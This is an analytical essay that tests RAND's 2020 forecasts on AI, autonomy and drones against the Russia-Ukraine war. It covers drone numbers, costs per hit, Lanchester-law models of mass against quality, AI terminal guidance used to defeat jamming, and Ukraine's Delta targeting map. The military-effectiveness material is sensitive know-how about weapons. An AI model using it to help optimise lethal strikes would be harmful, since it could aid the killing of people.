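# RAND's "The Future of Warfare in 2030": its forecasts on AI, autonomy and drones checked against the war in Ukraine

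## What the RAND study forecast, and how its claims can be tested

*The Future of Warfare* is a six-volume series on the wars that the United States might have to fight up to 2030. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, wrote it for the US Air Force and published it on May 11, 2020. One volume gives an overview and the project's conclusions. The other five cover geopolitics, military forces, the world economy, environment and geography, and the legal and political restraints on the use of force. The military volume has a chapter on artificial intelligence (AI).

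Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than two years after the study was published. Both armies have since come to rely on drones and have fielded weapons and software that use AI. Readers can now compare the study's forecasts with what happened in the war.

### How RAND's researchers built the forecast

Major weapons take years or decades to develop, so armed forces have to guess what wars they will use them in. Robert Gates, US secretary of defense from 2006 to 2011, joked that America's record of predicting its wars had been perfect since Vietnam: "We have never once gotten it right." *The Future of Warfare in 2030* (Cohen, Chandler and colleagues, 2020), the overview volume of RAND's study, starts from that remark and tries to explain the failures. It argues that planners didn't think enough about how politics, economics, geography, law and technology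 affect one another, and that they were seldom foolish or blind to technology. France fell in six weeks in 1940 although it had arguably the best tank on the western front. The US Army developed the helicopter that became its workhorse in Vietnam, but not the doctrine for fighting insurgents with it. RAND therefore tried to consider a broad range of factors in its own forecasts.

The Air Force's director of strategy, concepts and assessments sponsored the study to inform the next Air Force strategy. Ten researchers at Project AIR FORCE, RAND's federally funded research center for the Air Force, wrote the overview. The team reviewed scholarship and data sets and interviewed more than 120 officials, officers, academics and policy experts from more than 50 institutions. They worked in Britain, Germany, Poland, Belgium, Jordan, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and China. Russia and Ukraine,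 which had been in conflict since 2014, are not on that list.

The team then chose about half a dozen trends in each field, about three dozen in all. For each trend, they asked what scholars knew about its link to war, how it had shaped past wars, how it might change by 2030, and what that would mean for the US armed forces (Cohen, Han and Rhoades, 2020, *Geopolitical Trends and the Future of Warfare*). The overview volume regroups the trends under questions about whom the United States will fight, where, in what kind of war, how, when and why.

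All of those questions are about the United States. Cohen and colleagues defined war broadly, as an act of force to make an enemy do one's will, but they looked at it "through a U.S. lens", and especially the Air Force's. They were interested in a war between two other countries mainly because it might draw in the United States.

Research for the overview volume ended in August 2018, and for the geopolitical volume in October. The Air Force had a draft in September, but RAND did not publish the reports until May 2020. Their judgments therefore date from the summer of 2018, and it is fair to credit or blame the researchers only for what people could have known then.

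AI was a small part of the project. It is one of 35 trends listed in *Peering into the Crystal Ball* (Cohen, Chandler and colleagues, 2020), a short brief on the series. The overview volume includes a disclaimer that its writers "focused more on the future drivers of conflict than on new technologies". *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare* (Morgan and Cohen, 2020) covers AI more fully, as the last of its six military trends. The title of its AI chapter, "AI as a Class of Potentially Disruptive Technologies", is more cautious than the label in the overview volume, which omits "potentially".

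The overview volume hardly mentions drones. A footnote lists unmanned aerial vehicles, along with cameras and AI, as a way for governments to monitor big cities. A sentence on the shrinking American aircraft industry notes in parentheses that General Atomics supplies unmanned systems. The volume does not forecast the mass use of cheap drones as weapons. This omission matters because the overview presents RAND's conclusions from the whole series, but it does not show whether the other five volumes made such a forecast.

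### Seven claims about AI and weapons

The table below lists the claims that events in Ukraine can help test, with the wording that matters for grading them. The short names in the left-hand column are for convenience and are not RAND's.

| Claim | Wording | Volume | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster targeting | On AI: "it is certain that it will have a profound effect", beginning with "speeding up the pace of the targeting cycles" | Overview (Cohen and colleagues) | None on the effect; "no one can be certain just how" AI will shape war |
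| Autonomous weapons | Who will fight: "Highly advanced states". How: "Multidomain under nuclear shadow with autonomous weapons" | Overview (Cohen and colleagues) | None |
| No monopoly | "the United States will not have a monopoly on access to them"; key technologies "might not come from the defense industrial base at all" | Military (Morgan and Cohen) for the monopoly; overview (Cohen and colleagues) for the origin | None on the monopoly; "might" on the origin |
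| Trust in AI as a cause of war | "Regional aggressor believes its AI capabilities are sufficient to change the status quo" | Overview (Cohen and colleagues) | None |
| Easier violence | Nonstate actors and proxy forces "can destabilize states with increasing ease" | Overview (Cohen and colleagues) | None; put as a present fact |
| More mass | "the force will probably need to be larger than it is today"; industry will have "a diminished capacity to ramp up production" | Overview (Cohen and colleagues) | "Probably"; no figures |
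| Range and precision | Future wars "will likely place a premium on being able to operate at range"; forces "should invest in increasing their precision" | Overview (Cohen and colleagues) | "Likely" on range; precision is advice |

The prediction that AI would have a "profound effect" on war is too vague to be proved wrong. A claim that AI would speed up the targeting cycle, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result, can be tested by measuring whether the time from detection to strike has fallen and checking whether software is part of the reason.

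The claim about autonomous weapons is more specific, and so easier to prove wrong. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Cohen and colleagues expected such weapons in wars fought by "highly advanced states" across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, with a constant danger of nuclear escalation. The brief is narrower still. It sorts future American wars into four types: counterterrorism, gray-zone conflict (coercion below the level of open war), asymmetric conflict with a second-tier power such as Iran, and high-end conflict with a near peer (China or Russia). It marks AI "yes" for high-end conflict and "no" for the other three.

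Those three noes probably mean that AI, as a trend, adds to the danger or difficulty of a war with China or Russia, not that AI would be useless in smaller wars. In the same brief, Cohen and colleagues wrote that AI might help American forces in "both conventional and unconventional operations", and Morgan and Cohen thought it could help them find and target substate enemies. The entry under "who will fight" is clear and could prove wrong. If a middle-sized or poor country fields large numbers of autonomous weapons, the forecast will have been right about the weapon but wrong about who would have it.

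RAND's brief forecasts that AI will reduce the quality of American forces relative to their rivals, but Morgan and Cohen wrote that advanced systems "could restore U.S. qualitative advantages in conventional warfare" if the United States uses them effectively. Both statements are reasonable, since a technology that everyone can get will favor whoever uses it best. But together they cover nearly every outcome, so neither should count as a successful forecast if it comes true. The brief's forecast that AI will have no effect on American quantitative superiority is easier to prove wrong. RAND's thinking has since changed. Its *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) advises the US military to use AI in ways that "leverage mass" and deception.

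The forecast that the United States would have no monopoly on AI was close to a description of how things already stood in 2018, and it was hard to see then how it could turn out false. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that companies and universities, not the Department of Defense, were leading much of the research, and that China was putting large state resources into AI and Russia smaller ones. Rivals could also buy or steal what Americans invented. The passage is useful mainly for suggesting that the usual route from defense contractor to armed forces might matter less for AI than for aircraft.

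The claim that trust in AI could cause a war is interesting but very hard to check. It holds that a regional power might attack because it thinks its AI is good enough to win, whether or not it is. Confirming this would take evidence of what the attacker's leaders believed and how much that belief influenced their decision. Showing that the attacker had AI in its arsenal would not be enough, because it could have gone to war for unrelated reasons.

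RAND made the claim about easier violence as part of a trend it called the weakening of the state's monopoly on violence. The causes are partly technical, since better weapons and communications give small groups more destructive power, and partly political. Morgan and Cohen expected aggressive states to arm groups in regions they wanted to destabilize or annex, and weaker states to struggle to contain the result. The claim deserves less credit as a forecast because Ukraine in 2014 already fit that description well.

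The call for more mass rests on some concrete evidence. In 2016 the Air Force drew down its own stocks of precision munitions to sustain its campaign against the Islamic State, which presumably required only a fraction of the munitions that a war with a major power would. Of the world's 100 largest defense companies in 1991, 19 still existed in 2014. The United States had eleven prime contractors for advanced military fixed-wing aircraft in 1960 and three by the time RAND wrote. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the force should grow, and that munitions were arguably the worse shortage. One of their arguments for mass is that a platform "can be in only one place at one time". Their examples are aircraft and precision munitions, so their case for more mass is not necessarily a case for cheap, expendable machines.

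RAND's reasons for recommending range and precision matter as much as the recommendation itself. Cohen and colleagues wanted range because the Pacific is wide, because Iran and North Korea were buying missiles that could keep American aircraft at a distance, and because heat and rising seas might put some bases out of use. They wanted precision so that the United States could avoid the "legal and political backlash" that civilian deaths bring, though they left open whether Americans would care as much about this in a large war over core interests. Commanders may also value accuracy because it wastes fewer shells. If precision proves valuable in Ukraine for that reason, the war supports RAND's recommendation but not its argument for it.

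### How to grade a forecast without probabilities

The overview volume cites an earlier RAND count that gives reason for caution in scoring its forecasts. Of 66 predictions in ten major US defense reviews since the Cold War, 40 proved correct and another eight partly correct. That is a hit rate of 61 percent, or 67 percent if each partly correct prediction counts as half.

Although 67 percent looks respectable for predictions about world politics, the same reviews missed the September 11 attacks, the second Iraq war, the Arab Spring and Russia's aggression in Ukraine, which between them changed what American forces did for two decades. Counting these events as four more failures lowers the score only to 63 percent (44 out of 70). The method measures the wrong thing, because it gives a safe remark about urban growth the same weight as the outbreak of a war and leaves out events that nobody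 thought to predict.

So a percentage for the seven claims would mislead. Each one gets a grade of its own:

- A hit means that events in the war match the claim in substance, including who did the thing and roughly why.
- A partial hit means that some of it came true, or that it came true for different reasons or in different hands.
- A miss means that events went against it.
- "Not yet testable" applies where the answer depends on American forces in combat, on beliefs that nobody outside a government can see, or on the years still to come before 2030.

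A correct forecast deserves more credit if a well-informed person in August 2018 would have bet against it. Few would have bet on an American monopoly in AI, so RAND deserves little credit for correctly forecasting that there would be none. Many might have doubted that only highly advanced states would fight with autonomous weapons, or that an army's main problem would be running out of munitions, so RAND deserves more credit if those claims were right and more blame if they were wrong. A fair way to test a hedged forecast is to remove the "might" or "probably", check the bare statement, and then reduce the credit or blame to allow for the hedge.

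Forecasting researchers have a stricter tool, the Brier score, but it can't be used here because RAND's researchers expressed these claims in words, without probabilities. The score is a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gives and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance gets a penalty of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so false confidence is penalized heavily. To score a forecast that something is "likely", a grader would have to choose a probability for the word. If the forecast was correct, the penalty would be 0.16 if the grader chose 60 percent and 0.01 if the grader chose 90 percent. Any score would reflect the grader's reading of the word rather than RAND's skill.

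### Ukraine as a test case

Cohen and colleagues ranked the Middle East as the most likely place for a war involving American forces, with Europe below it "and possibly below the Indo-Pacific". They reasoned that nuclear weapons would deter both sides in Europe and that Russia was a declining power. They ranked the regions differently by danger to American interests, with the Indo-Pacific first, Europe second and the Middle East last.

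This ranking of American wars has not failed, because the United States has armed Ukraine without sending its own forces into battle. But events have contradicted some of the reasoning. The overview volume describes Russia and the United States as apparently "content to keep the conflict limited" in Ukraine, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Morgan and Cohen expected Russia to prefer methods that carried the least international reproach and the lowest risk of a clash with American forces. The invasion drew international reproach, though it avoided such a clash. But Cohen and colleagues also named Russian military action as the only foreseeable cause of an American war in Europe, and they warned that the fighting in Ukraine could widen.

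American troops are not fighting in Ukraine, which limits what the war can show about RAND's forecasts. The war provides good evidence on how fast armies find and hit targets, which states can field autonomous weapons and how quickly a large war uses up ammunition. It provides very little on whether AI has eroded or restored an American advantage, or on how large the US Air Force ought to be. Russia is one of the two near peers that RAND had in mind, but Ukraine has a much smaller economy and air force than the United States, and some of what both sides do with drones may substitute for what an American force would do with aircraft.

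Checking the forecasts early also makes them look slightly more accurate than they are, because some failures cannot be counted yet. The forecasts run to 2030, and the military volume looks ten to 15 years ahead. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2024, but in 2026 it cannot yet be counted as wrong unless events have moved the other way.

Another risk is learning too much from one war, and the overview volume gives many examples. European leaders before 1914 concluded from the Russo-Japanese War that attacking brought heavy losses but still worked. France concluded from the First World War that the next war would be static, and built the Maginot Line. American enthusiasts for high technology in the 1990s drew their lessons from the Gulf War and Kosovo, but the United States then fought long counterinsurgency campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cohen and colleagues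 also noted that a war with China, fought largely at sea, would look different from a land war with Russia in Europe. A small drone that dominates a front line in eastern Ukraine might not have the range to matter much in the Taiwan Strait.

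## Cheap drones and the return of mass

Ukraine entered the war with a few dozen large armed drones. By 2025, Nieczypor and Matuszak expected it to build 4.5 million drones in a year, or more than 12,000 a day, most of them small (cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025). Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones the year before. The Ukrainian figure is a forecast, and Putin had reason to exaggerate. But even if both figures are twice the true number, no earlier war involved guided weapons on this scale.

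### How drone use changed

In the first weeks of the invasion, the best-known drone was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish aircraft with a 12-meter wingspan that drops small guided bombs. It destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defense launchers while Russia's air defenses were disorganized. Once Russia organized them, the TB2 was too slow and too expensive to risk near the front. Small commercial quadcopters, cheap enough for an infantry unit to lose, took over much of the job of finding artillery targets.

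The FPV ("first-person view") drone came next. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and usually flies it into the target with an explosive attached. Volunteers and small workshops built the early ones from hobby-racing parts. A shortage of shells, severe in the winter of 2023–24 while the US Congress held up aid, led Ukraine's army to use FPV drones for jobs that artillery would otherwise have done. Russia soon did the same on a large scale.

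Most of these drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defense institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. Engineers on both sides changed frequencies, added terminal guidance (software that steers the last part of the flight) and, from 2024, replaced the radio with a fiber-optic cable. The cable unreels behind the drone and carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. But the spool leaves less weight for explosives, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Russia used these drones heavily against the roads supplying Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, and Ukraine then built its own.

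In the autumn of 2022 Russia began launching the Iranian-designed Shahed, a propeller-driven one-way attack drone that can fly more than 1,000 kilometers. It is far slower than a cruise missile but cheap enough to launch at cities and power stations night after night. Ukraine had few long-range missiles of its own, and its allies restricted the use of the missiles they supplied on Russian soil, so it built long-range drones to attack refineries, depots and airfields. The Shahed was also expensive to defend against, because a Patriot interceptor missile costs millions of dollars. Ukraine responded with small interceptor drones, which became important in 2025. They cost a few thousand dollars each and ram the attacker or explode beside it.

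### What a hit costs

The best independent figures on the effect of small drones come from interviews with Ukrainian units by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI. Their *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) attributes 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones. Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. His figure is an official's estimate that nobody can check against hospital records. A loss is also hard to attribute to one weapon when a mine stops a vehicle, a drone hits it and artillery destroys it.

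Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Drones that did hit armored vehicles usually failed to destroy them.

If a basic FPV drone costs $500 and 40 percent reach their targets, each hit costs $1,250. If only 20 percent do, each hit costs $2,500. If one hit in three destroys an armored vehicle, an assumption consistent with the RUSI finding, the drones needed to destroy one vehicle cost between $3,750 and $7,500. A modern tank costs several million dollars. Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, said in 2023 that the price of a single 155-millimeter artillery shell had risen from €2,000 to €8,000, and gunners usually need several shells to hit one vehicle.

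This sum leaves out the cost of the pilots, the reconnaissance drones and the many flights that find nothing to attack. It also treats shells and drones as substitutes, although a shell arrives within a minute or so in any weather, nobody can jam an ordinary one, and a barrage can keep infantry pinned down without hitting anyone. Still, a tank costs so much more than $7,500 that correcting for these omissions would not close the gap.

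### Have drones transformed war?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls the change "precise mass". For decades armies had to choose between small numbers of accurate weapons, such as cruise missiles and guided bombs, and large quantities of inaccurate fire. Horowitz argued in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024) that cheap sensors, commercial parts and software now let armies use accurate weapons in large numbers. If he is right, a country can now strike accurately and often without a rich country's arsenal.

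The war at sea offers some of the best evidence for this view. CNA (2025), an American research organization, found in its study of Russian military thought that Russia's Black Sea Fleet lost many warships and failed to keep control of the sea, even though Ukraine has no traditional navy. Ukraine did much of this damage with missiles and explosive drone boats. The Russian theorists CNA studied describe a "transparent battlefield" on land, where troops cannot gather for an attack without the enemy finding and striking them at once.

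Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, disputed the idea of a revolution in warfare in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). He argued that tank loss rates in Ukraine were not unprecedented, as they should have been if new weapons had made tanks obsolete. Germany and the Soviet Union each lost more tanks in 1943 than they had owned at the start of that year. Results in Ukraine also varied widely while the technology stayed much the same. Ukrainian forces broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022 but stalled against deep minefields and prepared trenches in the summer of 2023. Biddle concluded that how well an army digs in, disperses and combines its arms still explains results better than its equipment does.

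Antonio Calcara and four co-authors had reached a similar conclusion about larger drones in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They studied the fighting in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones did well against poorly organized air defenses and badly against competent ones. They saw this as part of an old contest between hiding and finding, in which neither attackers nor weak states had gained a lasting advantage. The fate of the TB2 in Ukraine fits their argument very well, but the FPV drone fits it less well because an army can lose most of its FPV drones and still gain more than it loses.

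In early 2024, much of the evidence still favored the skeptics. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that drones were changing the war "in an evolutionary rather than revolutionary fashion". Most drones still had human pilots, few were networked together, and their small size kept their effects local. Because the parts were commercial, each side could quickly copy the other's inventions, so neither gained a decisive edge. Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan, in a paper for SCSP (2024), an American technology policy group, thought drones were more disruptive than CNAS did, but agreed that drones "by themselves" were not transforming war. They attributed the change to combining drones with digital command systems and with networks of civilian and military sensors.

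Some of this has dated, because Biddle wrote before FPV drones were the main cause of vehicle losses. A comparison with tank losses in 1943 is of little use for judging a front where crews now hide their tanks from drones. By May 2025, *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was describing drones as "revolutionizing battlefield dynamics". In June 2026, Scharre (2026), a leading writer on military AI, called the conflict with Iran America's "first taste of a new era of warfare" and argued that the United States would not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

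But the skeptics' main point still holds. Millions of drones have not restored movement to the front or given either army a decisive victory, and both armies still use the old tools of war. RAND Europe's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a review of published research on the war, lists the endurance of trench warfare alongside drones "in vast numbers" as one of its main themes. Watling and Reynolds found that drones worked best in combination with artillery. According to CNA, even the Russian theorists who write about a transparent battlefield have kept most of their prewar doctrine. They want to restore their army's ability to maneuver by making it larger and suppressing the enemy's reconnaissance and strike weapons.

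The two camps are partly answering different questions. Drones have plainly changed how soldiers die, how they move supplies and what an army has to buy. It is much less clear whether drones have changed who wins, since both sides have them. The first set of changes matters more for grading RAND's claims, which were about what forces would need.

### RAND's later work on quantity

The 2020 overview volume hardly mentioned drones, but not because RAND lacked interest in them. Hamilton and Ochmanek's *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (2020) evaluated ways to use cheap drones against a capable enemy that same year. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) traces the developments behind today's drone warfare to the early 2010s, well before the forecasters finished their research. It describes warfare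 with large numbers of expendable machines, each costing orders of magnitude less than a purpose-built military platform but "good enough" for its share of the mission.

*Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable* (Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues, 2025), RAND's main study of what Ukraine means for American forces, is more cautious. It asks which features of the war would recur in a fight between the United States and a near peer. The US Air Force's commands for Europe and Africa commissioned it as part of a series of five reports, as Taran (2025), the head of a Ukrainian school for drone operators, explains in *War without victory*. The study attributes many of the armies' difficulties to neither side controlling the air. An air force that could bomb the enemy's artillery, depots and drone crews at will might not need millions of FPV drones. But the United States cannot count on such control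 against China, and the study advises it to buy affordable munitions with longer range.

Burdette and colleagues went further in January 2026, examining how AI might change four contests in war, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from their report in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous jets, even though each jet is nine times as effective as a drone.

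The result follows from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Let J be the number of jets, D the number of drones, and let each jet destroy drones at nine times the rate at which each drone destroys jets. Each side then loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dJ/dt = −D and dD/dt = −9J

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that 9J² − D² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. The jets start with a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones with 950² = 902,500. When the last jet falls, the number of drones left is the square root of the difference, about 304. The drone side has lost about 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

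In this model, a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so the effect of numbers is squared. A three-to-one advantage in numbers therefore cancels a nine-to-one advantage in quality. Burdette and colleagues chose nine because Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage in quality over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. They suggest that this is about the largest advantage in quality one advanced military can expect over another.

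They argue that robots make large forces affordable. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or years of flight training, and an air force can store it like a missile. ScienceBlog reports their estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 J-20s. If the 300 superior jets cost at least as much as J-20s, the side that wins with drones also spends about a third less.

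These results depend on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy, that survivors switch at once to a new target and that nobody retreats or brings in reinforcements. Those conditions suit aimed, direct fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) explains that the usual model for artillery fired at an area, or for a series of duels, is a linear law, in which strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. It adds that real battles are much less predictable than either law implies. Under the linear law, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and they win with about 194 left. The drone side would then need more than 2,700 aircraft, at the price of 574 J-20s, so relying on mass would be more expensive.

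FPV drones in Ukraine do not fit Lanchester's square law neatly. They seldom fight one another, each pilot normally flies one at a time, and jamming can defeat many at once. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* uses Lanchester's laws to explain why drones have upset the old rules of mass, but the war has not shown that doubling an army's drones quadruples its strength. The calculation is better read as showing that quantity can beat quality under plausible conditions.

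Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker object in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (2024) that superior weapons also cause "virtual attrition," which loss counts don't capture. An enemy who fears these weapons, they argue, keeps its ships farther away, disperses its aircraft or spends money on defenses, and so loses fighting power before anyone fires. The war in Ukraine offers support for this, since Russia moved aircraft and ammunition depots back from the front to escape a fairly small number of Western missiles. Long-range drones can have the same effect, though, so the argument favors weapons the enemy fears, which need not be expensive. A 2026 RAND assessment, as summarized in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), found that quantity may become more cost-effective but that sophisticated platforms will keep their place.

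Burdette and colleagues also doubt that battlefields will stay transparent. They expect AI to help armies hide by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. Part of their argument is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. But this concerns the hardest cases, and an approximate answer may be enough for a commander who only needs to find most of the trucks on one road.

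### Grades for violence, mass, and range and precision

**RAND's forecast that violence would become easier was partly right but deserves little credit.** Better technology did give small groups more destructive power, but in Ukraine the main beneficiary was a state defending itself against a stronger one. Russia's proxies in the Donbas had failed to bring Ukraine under Moscow's control by 2022, and Russia resorted to its regular army. The Wagner Group's mutiny in June 2023, when a private army seized a Russian military headquarters and marched toward Moscow, is closer to what RAND feared, but Wagner fought with tanks and air-defense missiles supplied by the Russian state. The forecast looks stronger outside Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes armed drones passing from state arsenals to insurgents, and Scharre includes nonstate actors among those who can now "punch above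 their weight". But Islamic State had already dropped grenades from small drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, so this trend was visible before RAND finished its research.

**RAND's forecast that more mass would be needed was partly right and deserves substantial credit.** *Ukraine and the New Way of War* (Lissner and Warden, 2026) recalls that many analysts expected a short war. Instead, the war was long and used up munitions faster than Western factories could replace them, as Cohen and colleagues had warned. The US Army raised its output of 155-millimeter shells from about 14,000 a month before the invasion to about 40,000 in 2025, but it missed its goal of 100,000 by that October. RAND's warning about industry was therefore sound for shells. However, RAND missed the other way to get mass, which was to have small firms build cheap weapons from commercial parts, and that route expanded extremely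 fast. It is not yet possible to test whether the US Air Force itself needs to be larger.

RAND's forecast about range and precision was partly right, and both have proved valuable. Long-range drones have struck targets deep inside Russia and Ukraine, and the danger from enemy missiles, one of RAND's reasons for wanting range, has shaped where both sides keep aircraft and supplies. But the most numerous precision weapon of the war, the FPV drone, usually works within a few tens of kilometers of the front. RAND wanted precision in order to spare civilians. Armies in Ukraine value it mainly because it saves ammunition and kills soldiers, and it has not reliably protected civilians. UN human rights monitors found that in January 2025 short-range drones, whose pilots can see what they are about to hit, caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon.

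## AI and autonomy in Ukrainian and Russian weapons

RAND's two most direct claims about AI were that it would speed up the targeting cycle and that highly advanced states would fight with autonomous weapons. Software now performs some tasks in many Ukrainian and Russian weapons, but makers and ministries often call a weapon autonomous even when a person still chooses its targets. Ukrainian law does not define "autonomous", and Ukrainian sources often use it to mean "unmanned".

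*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar found that AI could recognize a tank or steer the last part of a flight, but that weapons in use typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. She told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

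Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published after November 2025, drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts and found no fully autonomous weapons. But Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* on December 5 that some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator.

The table divides the work into six tasks. The CSIS entries date from early 2025 and are probably low for late 2026.

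| Task | Ukraine | Russia | What a person still decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | AI video analysis; acoustic sensors covering about 20,000 square kilometers (CSIS) | Recognition software in some drones | What most of the video showed |
| Sharing and assigning targets | Delta, on the phones or tablets of almost every unit commander (CSIS) | No equivalent of Delta yet (Euromaidan Press) | What to strike, and with what |
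| Navigating without satellite signals | Short-range and long-range drones | Drones and cruise missiles (Kryzhanivska) | The destination |
| Terminal guidance | In service with dozens of units | In service; no public count | The target |
| Choosing targets | Tests and a maker's claim | Some designs, apparently including drones sent against Kyiv | When and where to launch |
| Coordinating groups | Small groups, usually of three | Experiments; no public count | The target |

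### Why jamming makes terminal guidance valuable

An FPV drone's radio link is usually worst just before impact, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to any jammer guarding the target, and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target on the screen and locks on from outside that radius, on average from about a kilometer away. Software then steers the drone, so it no longer needs the link.

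Delay is a problem even without jamming. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two or three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometers an hour covers 33 to 50 meters in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a place the truck has already left.

In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watches a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test one of these drones. The pilot chose a car as the target, waited for the software to lock on to it and let go of the controls. The software can fly the drone for the last 500 meters. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, and a person selects the target in each attack.

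Terminal guidance does not help a pilot who loses the link before finding a target. It works poorly when the target is only a few pixels wide, or when smoke, fog, camouflage or a decoy confuses the software. After Ukraine's Spiderweb raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and laid tires on them, which can make a plane look different from the images stored in a drone. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted. A drone that locks on to a tank will probably hit it, but not necessarily where its armor is thinnest.

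Long-range drones must cross wide belts of jamming to reach targets deep inside Russia. Some navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps and satellite images. UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) describes similar guidance for missiles. But people still do much of the work. CSIS found that operators of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian refineries, received a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages beforehand and flew most of the final approach by hand.

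### What the hit rates measure

The most widely used figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Its interviewees also said that ordinary FPV missions succeeded 10–15 percent of the time, and that missions flown by highly skilled pilots succeeded 30–50 percent of the time. CSIS collected these numbers by early 2025. It does not say how many flights they cover, and it describes no trial comparing assisted and unassisted drones against the same targets.

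If the reported figures are accurate, the software multiplies an average pilot's hit rate by 3.5 to 8, but a skilled pilot's by only 1.4 to 2.7. Soldiers can learn the assisted modes in half an hour to a day, so an army short of expert pilots gains the most.

The higher figure is hard to accept as a share of all drones launched. A drone hits only if it survives the flight, its pilot finds a target and the final approach succeeds:

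P(hit) = P(arrives) × P(finds a target) × P(final approach succeeds)

Terminal guidance mainly improves the last term. The 70–80 percent probably counts only drones that got close enough to lock on. If it counted all launched drones, about 75 of every 100 would hit, so at least 75 would have to reach and find a target. If only 15 of every 100 hit without guidance, at least 60 of the 85 failures, or about 70 percent, would have to happen in the last few hundred meters. But jamming, faulty parts, bad weather and empty roads stop many drones sooner than that.

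If 60 percent of drones instead reach the final approach, and guidance raises the success rate of that approach from 25 to 80 percent, the overall hit rate rises from 15 to 48 percent. That is still a threefold gain, close to the "three to four times" in CSIS's summary.

The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100, so even a much smaller gain in hit rate would justify buying it. If the module raises the price of a drone from $500 to $600, it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 15 to 18 percent. At 48 percent, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $1,250. The company's founder told NPR that AI could make an army "10,000 times more effective", but no published hit rate comes close to supporting that claim.

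Most drones probably still lack this help. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply another 33,000 guidance kits. Kryzhanivska reported in her November 14 newsletter that Ukraine had budgeted for 9 million drones in 2026. Even ten orders the size of Auterion's would equip fewer than 4 percent of them.

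### Delta and the speed of targeting

Delta is Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield. Every day it takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text, and it shows troops where the enemy is. Much of its value comes from putting everyone's reports in one place, which does not require AI.

The AI video analysis began as a volunteer project. In 2022 the team that became Avengers, now part of the defense ministry's Delta project, trained software on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. After the Russians left northern Ukraine, the cameras recorded little of use, so the team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles are smaller and appear from changing angles. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, worked better than one large model.

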